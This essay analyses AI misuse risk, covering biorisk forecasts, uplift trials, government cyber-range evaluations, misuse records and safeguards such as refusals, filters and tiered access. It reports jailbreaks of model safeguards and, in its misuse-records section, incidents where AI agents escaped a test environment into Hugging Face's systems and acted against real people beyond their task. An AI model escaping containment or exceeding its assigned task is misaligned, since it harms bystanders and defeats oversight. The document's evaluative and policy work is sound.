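Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help people compare risks and set priorities. That seems right for the general direction of the results, since the simulated experts were more cautious than the humans. I would put less weight on the ranking of the nine scenarios, which depends almost entirely on the simulated experts' opinions.

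The study also leaves out defenders' responses and the effect of safeguards, either of which could change the totals. It assumes that attackers can use all of an AI model's capabilities, because people could still get around the safeguards on leading models in 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula but adds a term for how a developer releases its model, so the same capabilities can produce different amounts of harm under different access conditions.

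### Why one model does not fit every misuser

The formula works well for modelling organised crime because there are many gangs, they attack repeatedly, and most of the damage is financial. If a model predicts that losses will triple but they stay flat for two years, researchers know they have to correct the model.

Almost no individual or small group that wanted to kill large numbers of people has ever succeeded, so there is no reliable rate of attempts or successes to put into the formula. Few people have both the wish to do this and the necessary skill, and the main concern is that AI could give the skill to some of those who have only the wish. A small improvement in skill among millions of untrained people could then matter more than a large one among a few thousand specialists.

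States already employ specialists. Only a few states are capable of the most sophisticated attacks, so AI can't add many actors. Nobody can run a realistic experiment in which a foreign intelligence service attacks its targets with and without AI. The harm also depends on how other states react. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers war the largest misuse threat and describes how AI could make a great-power conflict seem all-or-nothing, which would give each side more reason to strike first. In such a case, the four factors are no longer separate, because the damage each side expects affects whether anyone attacks.

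The formula works even less well when a government misuses AI against its own citizens. Surveillance is continuous and may be legal, so there are no separate attempts to count and no moment when it succeeds. A better model would account for who can give orders to the police, whether courts can stop them, and how easily a new government could undo what the old one did. Martin thinks permanent totalitarian rule is less plausible than a catastrophic war, though his ratings rest on intuition rather than rigorous evidence.

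Analysts who use different threat models can also reach opposite policy conclusions. Martin points out that surveillance meant to catch terrorists may gradually expand into a tool of repression. A new surveillance programme would therefore look beneficial to an analyst who models only terrorists and dangerous to one who models only governments, so anyone deciding on the programme needs both models.

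### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

There are few past cases of individuals causing mass deaths, so researchers have turned to forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that large language models had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

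The experts' median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures knowledge of how to solve problems in laboratory experiments. Several other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers. Even at the minimum of 100,000 deaths, an increase of 1.2 percentage points means 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Over a decade, a constant annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

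The experts thought that precautions could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. The institute's fuller description of the scenario also requires leading models to be closed, so the lower estimate does not apply if equally capable open-weight models are available.

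AI progressed much faster than the experts forecast. Most expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, months after they had answered, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top-performing group of virologists on the test. By then, AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, a second ability in the survey.

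This doesn't mean that the annual risk is now 1.5%. The experts may have been right about the risk and wrong only about the date, or the test may have been easier for AI than they assumed and a worse measure of what an attacker could do. A later survey by the same institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the second explanation. It asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median estimate was again 0.3%, although AI had already passed the virology threshold. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after a laboratory trial found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help. The comparison between the surveys is rough because they polled different people. The later survey also counted outbreaks from laboratory accidents as human-caused,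 so misuse accounts for only part of the risk.

### The dispute over speculative threat models

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They found existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency. They held that a sound assessment needs a convincing threat model and a reliable way to test it, and that the field had neither.

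Peppin and colleagues objected mainly that researchers had concentrated on access to information, which is an early step. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and then has to release the pathogen. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected a chatbot's help with information to these later steps. They also insisted on comparing AI with the internet, since a model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little risk. They wanted researchers to analyse every step from getting information to releasing the pathogen, and to pay more attention to AI tools built for biology.

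Part of their argument applied only to the models of 2024. By late 2025, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described language models as performing at expert level in biological domains. But the objection about the missing steps doesn't depend on how well a model answers questions.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites this criticism as one side of the debate. He doesn't answer it point by point. Instead he builds a model of nearly the whole chain for one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic. Its six parameters are:

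1. how many people there are with a given level of training;
2. what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory;
3. what share the authorities or other defences would still stop;
4. what share would try in a given year;
5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
6. how many people would die if it did.

Righetti then supposes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps attackers with planning. Without further precautions, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The abstract on GovAI's website gives these lower percentages as Righetti's own conclusion.

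His risk estimate also depends heavily on intent. The number of people able to carry out such an attack grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. He estimates that about 0.3 per million of those biologists would try each year, compared with 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates, and assumes that AI would double the second figure. The risk is proportional to these shares, so it would be ten times smaller if they were.

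This modelling responds well to the complaint that nobody had looked beyond information, but less well to the complaint that the work is speculative, because several of the most important numbers are still judgements. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline is 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70, which is far larger than the effect he attributes to AI. The relative increase may be more reliable than the estimated risk with or without AI, since some errors, such as a wrong estimate of the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, change both risks by the same proportion.

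The historical record is also little help in choosing between Righetti's two estimates. If the annual risk were 0.15%, there would be a 93% chance of fifty years passing without an epidemic of this kind, and if it were 1%, the chance would still be 61%. At an annual risk of 6%, the chance would be only 5%, so fifty years without such an epidemic could rule out very high estimates.

A government therefore has to choose how to act on a wide range of estimates. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) says regulators can use the upper end of a range to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules. For the AI scenario, Righetti's range runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. The lower end equals his central estimate without AI and would seem to justify doing nothing new, while the upper end would justify very expensive precautions.

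Better evidence could narrow the range in some places. Experiments can show how many people succeed at laboratory work with and without AI, and whether screening catches suspicious orders, but not how many people would attempt mass murder if they thought they could succeed. For that number, Righetti and his critics will probably have to keep relying on case studies and judgement.

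## Measuring how much AI helps attackers

Experiments can show how much better people would do with AI at starting an epidemic or breaking into a power company, but not how many people want to do these things. Measuring this improvement, called uplift, requires the success rates with and without AI. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) divide the research into three stages. Researchers first ask whether a system could serve a malicious purpose at all, then how well it would do so compared with other methods, and finally whether anyone uses it that way in practice.

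Evidence of how much AI helps attackers comes, in order of increasing cost, from question sets, simulated tasks, controlled trials in which half the participants get AI help, and records of real misuse. Question sets are quick to run but don't show whether anyone could carry out an attack. Records of misuse describe real attacks, but they become available only after those attacks have happened.

### Question sets

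The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest AI models scored between 55% and 61%. Biology novices who could consult AI scored 28%, which was higher than the experts but only about half what the models scored alone, so the novices apparently failed to draw out or recognise many correct answers. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used different models, but a model's score clearly can't be treated as the score of a person using it.

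Question sets are popular because developers can reuse them. Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial described below, wrote for METR (2026) that the virology test cost an estimated $400,000. Developers can run the test on each new model in the days or weeks between finishing and releasing it.

For some years, low scores were reassuring because a model that couldn't answer questions about an experiment probably couldn't guide a beginner through it either. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer use the tests to rule out danger. A high score doesn't establish that a beginner would succeed with the model's help, however. Low scores can also mislead, because of what Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. Testers who fail to elicit an ability can't be sure the model lacks it, since a better prompt or an extra tool might bring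 it out.

A model may also have seen the answers during training, which testers can avoid by asking about unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 such results from seven academics. The model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. A set this small gives only a coarse score, and collecting it takes much more work than writing questions from textbooks.

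### Simulated attacks

Simulation suits hacking particularly well, because testers can build a practice network from the same software that companies run. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls these networks cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all the steps.

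In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

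A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds in 6 could have a rate from 26% to 88%. The apparent doubling between versions of Mythos Preview may therefore be partly luck.

The next improvement was too large to be due to chance. AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.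 A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

AISI attached several caveats to this result, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get from them. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test largely skipped initial entry, where many real attacks may fail. The network was also small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

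A range without active defenders also leaves out the chance that somebody notices the attack and stops it. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that a person acted on. An attacker would finish unnoticed about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). At 10% per step, that would fall to about 3% of the time. A careful attacker could trigger fewer alerts, but AISI's April tests imposed no penalty for triggering them, so the tests don't show how well the models could avoid detection.

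Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no team monitoring them, so it was more like a small firm with nobody on duty at night than like a bank. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

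The ranges also don't measure uplift in the strict sense. They show what a model does alone, and AISI didn't test how much the models would help a human attacker. A model would get the same score whether it saved time and wages for an experienced gang that could already take over such a network or gave an amateur a new ability.

AISI also measures the pace of progress with shorter hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

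An official who drew up a two-year plan using the November estimate would have expected models to handle tasks 8 times as long by the end of it, but the revised February estimate implies tasks about 34 times as long. In a separate study with ten professional security experts, Lyptus Research estimated that the doubling time has been 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, models would handle tasks about 19 times as long after two years.

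These figures are imprecise. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tasks are now too short to measure the best models. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task to compare models over time, which makes all of them look weaker than they are. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

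Open-weight models are not far behind the leading closed models. When AISI tested them on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. If the gap stays this size, safeguards on the leading closed models may give defenders as little as half a year before people can download a model with similar abilities.

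### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can measure uplift directly by randomly assigning some people to work with AI and others to work without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind for laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests how much AI helps with biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

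Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

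Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference of one person. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was less informative than hoped because so few people succeeded. It was designed for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

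Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines evidence from related tasks into a single estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 20% of novices complete without AI, this means about 28% would complete it with AI, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but other findings also suggest that AI helped. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. A real attacker might have longer than the trial's eight weeks, so progress that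 didn't lead to success in the trial could still matter.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped less than they had thought, while people without it became more convinced that they were missing out. The heaviest AI users did no better on the one task that had enough successes to check. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong.

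Novices may have had low success rates because they lacked the manual skill that comes only with practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggest that bad advice was also to blame. They reread the AI group's conversations and notebooks for a task whose first step, planning, could be done entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

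The higher figure probably overstates the novices' practical skill, since those who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Still, it implies that practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it first seemed, and better models can correct planning mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential errors they found.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still writing about what future uplift studies could find. Righetti had proposed running a trial about every six months to check whether the question sets that developers use between trials are still a good guide. He thinks staff are harder to find than money. The original trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology questions cost, but it took four people more than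 a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

A repeat of the study would still cover only part of an attack. Hong and colleagues gave beginners a working laboratory and all the materials, and never required them to combine the separate tasks into one project. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are scarce and success is difficult to define when the research is new.

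Persuasion is easier to test realistically, because many scams and propaganda campaigns depend mainly on conversation. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Canvassers are a demanding baseline, since they persuade people for a living. But a propagandist also has to get strangers to start listening, and AI that can persuade people to donate may not be able to change their vote. These obstacles could be one reason why manipulation with AI was not yet widespread in early 2026.

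### How the trial changed the forecasts

Before the Active Site results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Most expected far more novices to succeed than did, and expected AI to help them a great deal.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
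| Median forecast, experienced forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The groups were too small for this ranking to be certain.

The trial's results surprised most of the forecasters, but their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. An outbreak counted if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again three months after the first survey, knowing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their views also became noticeably more alike. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, the fall in the median means 100 fewer expected deaths a year.

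Parry and colleagues then asked how the results of a future trial would change the risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. Both answers are close to what one would get by splitting the 0.3% into a fixed 0.2% and a 0.1% that grows in proportion to novices' success rate in the laboratory. Five times the success rate gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%, and ten times gives 1.2%.

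This interpretation is rough, because the median of a group needn't match any one person's reasoning, but it would explain why the forecasts moved so little. If beginners' laboratory skill accounts for a third of the risk, no measurement of that skill can lower the estimated total by much. The rest would come from people who are already skilled, accidents, and the other factors in the harm formula, such as how many people try.

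A small change in the estimate can still affect policy if the estimate is near a point where the decision changes. Suppose a government would require expensive checks on orders of synthetic DNA once the annual risk passed 0.5%. The actual result would not change its decision, since 0.2% and 0.3% are both below that threshold. A fivefold uplift would have raised the estimate to 0.7% and triggered the checks. For that government, the trial was worth paying for because the result could have changed its decision.

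The forecasters didn't expect that to happen soon. Their median prediction was that novices with AI would have a 7% success rate if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These numbers may be too low, given how far respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey underestimated AI's progress in virology. But the forecasters had just overestimated how well novices would do, so they had good reason to be cautious.

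### Records of real misuse

Developers look for misuse among their own users. At Google DeepMind, a team reviews and investigates suspicious activity across the company's models, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Security firms usually examine a victim's network after a break-in and have to work out from the traces whether the attackers used AI, and for what. Outside researchers sometimes reach the attackers in other ways. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge described how Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosive devices.

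The best-known case from a developer's own records is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consultancy Booz Allen, calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. The paper adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country.

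Such cases show that people do use AI this way, but they are much weaker evidence of uplift because there is no comparison group. A spy agency that uses AI for most of a break-in might have been able to do it with its own staff, though more slowly or against fewer targets. The militants who asked chatbots about explosives might have found the same information in an old manual. To estimate what AI added, an investigator would have to know how the group fared before it had AI, or how similar groups fare without it.

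The records are also a skewed sample, since attackers try to stay hidden. Suppose that 100 amateurs and 100 professionals misuse a model, and that its developer catches half of the amateurs but only 5% of the professionals. Its threat report would describe 50 amateurs and 5 professionals, and a reader might conclude that most misuse came from amateurs. If the developer then doubled its detection rate for professionals, the next report would show twice as many of them, even if the number misusing the model had stayed the same. An increase in reported cases can therefore reflect more misuse, more users or better monitoring. Telling these apart would require knowing how many accounts the developer examined and how it chose them.

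Developers also decide which cases to publish. A company may want to show that it is vigilant, or that its model is powerful, and it may prefer not to describe an attack it missed for months. Anthropic disclosed a serious misuse of its own product, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't inspect the accounts it based its conclusions on. Booz Allen retells the case without independently confirming it, and uses it to argue that the United States should develop its own AI attack and defence capabilities faster. Developers' records also leave out open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

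Counts of misuse should exclude attacks that nobody ordered. Booz Allen describes the espionage campaign and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as stages of the same shift. That is technically fair, since AI carried out most of both attacks. But only the espionage was misuse, because people directed it. The July break-in was an accident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems on their own. It adds to the evidence from cyber ranges about what a model can do to a real network, but it is not evidence of how many people want to attack such networks. The remedies also differ, since checking customers' identities might have hindered the spies but would not have stopped an agent that its own developer was testing.

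Measuring misuse has caused accidents of this kind. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which is safer but a little less realistic, because real attackers can look things up.

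No comparable accident is known in biology. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or released a pathogen.

### Whether to publish the results

A detailed study of uplift could tell an attacker which model to use, which steps it handles well and where beginners go wrong. But if the researchers keep it secret, a minister deciding on new rules must take their word for the results. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) approach this choice by asking whether publication would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they are able to use it, whether a defence exists and how quickly defenders can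 put it in place.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can send everyone a fix. They warned against assuming the same of AI research. If someone publishes a better way to imitate voices, no software update will stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

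By this reasoning, AISI was probably right to publish the Zero Energy results. Haigh followed them with advice to fix weaknesses within hours, take unprotected old systems offline and keep tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, so the defences already exist and organisations mainly need a reason to adopt them quickly. Publication is harder to justify in biology because, although a company that sells synthetic DNA can tighten its checks quickly, developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than distributing a software update.

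An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing the Active Site trial and approved publication. The board wasn't wholly independent, because two of the trial's funders each had a seat, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. But the funders had no authority over the trial's design, and the decision was relatively easy because AI had helped so little. A board reviewing a trial that found a fivefold uplift would have more reason to withhold details, and policymakers would need those details more. If boards withhold details in such cases, the public evidence will look more reassuring than the complete evidence.

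One compromise is to publish a study's design and success rates, withhold the technical details, and let trusted outsiders read everything. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, SecureBio has reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and describes this as the first external review of its kind. Such a review means policymakers don't have to rely only on the company that wants to sell the model, though they still can't check the evidence themselves. These reviews would be more convincing if the developer didn't choose the reviewer and if the reviewer could publish disagreements.

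Partial publication also limits misuse only if readers can't fill in what is missing, and AI may make that easier to do. Some developers of biological AI tools release only part of their methods or data, in some cases to limit misuse. In October 2026, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* introduced a test, built with SecureBio, of whether coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this. If they do, researchers would have to revisit Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether attackers can use what they read each time a stronger coding model came out, even for papers that seemed safe when published.

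## Research on preventing misuse and limiting its damage

Withholding a paper's technical details keeps a dangerous ability away from some attackers, but misuse can also be stopped later. A developer can limit what its model can do, who may use it and which requests it answers, and can monitor accounts for signs of an attack. If an attacker gets past these measures, the damage still depends on how well the victims have prepared.

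In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Anderljung and Hazell call this sequence the Misuse Chain and use fake pornographic images as an example. The developer of an image model can block sexual images and keep the model's parameters private so that users can't remove the block. Social media companies can find the images that people make anyway and stop them from spreading. Courts can then punish the people responsible.

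In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) focus on the later part of the chain. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or who has it. For example, to protect itself from criminals who use AI to write convincing emails to its staff, an arms manufacturer can make employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise such emails, and let very few people open sensitive files. It can also put false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys stolen files can't rely on them.

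### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell prefer the later measures where they work, because people who act later know more. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from a specialist the owner hired to test it. The developer often can't tell which, so a restriction on the model affects both. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions are most justified when the potential harm is severe, later measures work badly, and legitimate users would hardly notice.

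Toxic chemicals are one of their cases. In 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery model to produce a list of more than 40,000 toxins within hours. Nobody can protect every possible target from poison, but a developer could keep such a model on its own servers, block highly toxic results and approve exceptions for people working on countermeasures.

The paper behind the post, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, also offers a numerical test, which multiplies two ratios:

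**value ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

**targetedness ratio** = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a restriction is worth having if the product is above 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives a million legitimate requests for help with hacking each month, worth $10 each, and a thousand malicious ones that cause $2,000 of harm each. The value ratio is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, so this use of the model does five times as much good as harm. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 18. The product of the two ratios is 3.6, which equals the $1.8 million of harm the filter prevents divided by the $0.5 million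 of benefit it destroys.

The result changes if attackers can switch to another model. If three-quarters of the blocked attackers get the same help from an open-weight model, the filter prevents only a quarter as much harm and the product falls to 0.9. Some of the blocked defenders could switch too, so blocking them would do less harm, but a bank might not let its staff use an unapproved model.

The test is less useful for catastrophes. Suppose one request in ten million leads to an epidemic that does $100 billion of damage, and the others are still worth $10 each. The value ratio is then about 1,000, and even a filter that blocked half of all requests at random would pass easily. But nobody can measure whether the right figure is one in ten million or one in ten billion, and the test's result depends almost entirely on that figure.

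### Safeguards on a model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways for a developer to make a safety case, which is an argument that a release is safe. The developer can show that the model fails at tasks an attacker would need, or that safeguards keep attackers from using the model's capabilities. Developers increasingly need the safeguards because models now outscore experts on most biology question sets.

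The most basic safeguard is refusal training. After a model's initial training, the developer trains it to decline harmful requests. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the initial training data, but this isn't enough on its own. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that people can partly restore the missing ability by training the model further.

Filters work separately from the model's own refusals. An input filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Early filters were crude. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 rejected a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

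Account monitoring uses more information than either kind of filter. A single question about a software flaw is weak evidence of misuse, but two hundred questions about the same company's network from an account opened yesterday are worth investigating. The developer can then limit or close the account. Most legitimate users lose some privacy but are otherwise unaffected.

Attackers have got around refusals and filters on leading models many times. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model as good at hacking as its own Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI later reported that in its tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*.

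This is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be about 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). If the developer closed the account after three refusals, the chance would be about 23%. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and an attacker could open another account, but the calculation shows why developers combine refusals with monitoring and identity checks.

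It is harder to establish how much these protections hinder legitimate users. OpenAI conceded that Astra's protections might occasionally interrupt legitimate work. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Without knowing the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses, nobody can calculate the targetedness ratio or judge whether a refusal rate of 91.5% justifies the disruption to legitimate work.

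Tiered access avoids part of this problem by giving different people different versions of a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats control over access as the most important layer of protection, because the other safeguards can be enforced only if the developer keeps control of the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sketches a scheme for hacking abilities:

| Who | What they get |
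|---|---|
| Makers of major operating systems, security products and widely used software | The full model with minimal safeguards |
| Other trusted organisations, such as smaller infrastructure operators | A model with some safeguards reduced |
| Everyone else | The ordinary model, with safeguards against risky cyber requests |

The makers of major software get access first because they have the skill to use the model, enough security to stop attackers from stealing their access, and products that many others depend on. The drawback is that the easiest victims may be places like a rural hospital with one overworked technician, which has none of these advantages.

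### Early access for defenders in 2026

Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview before any public release. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

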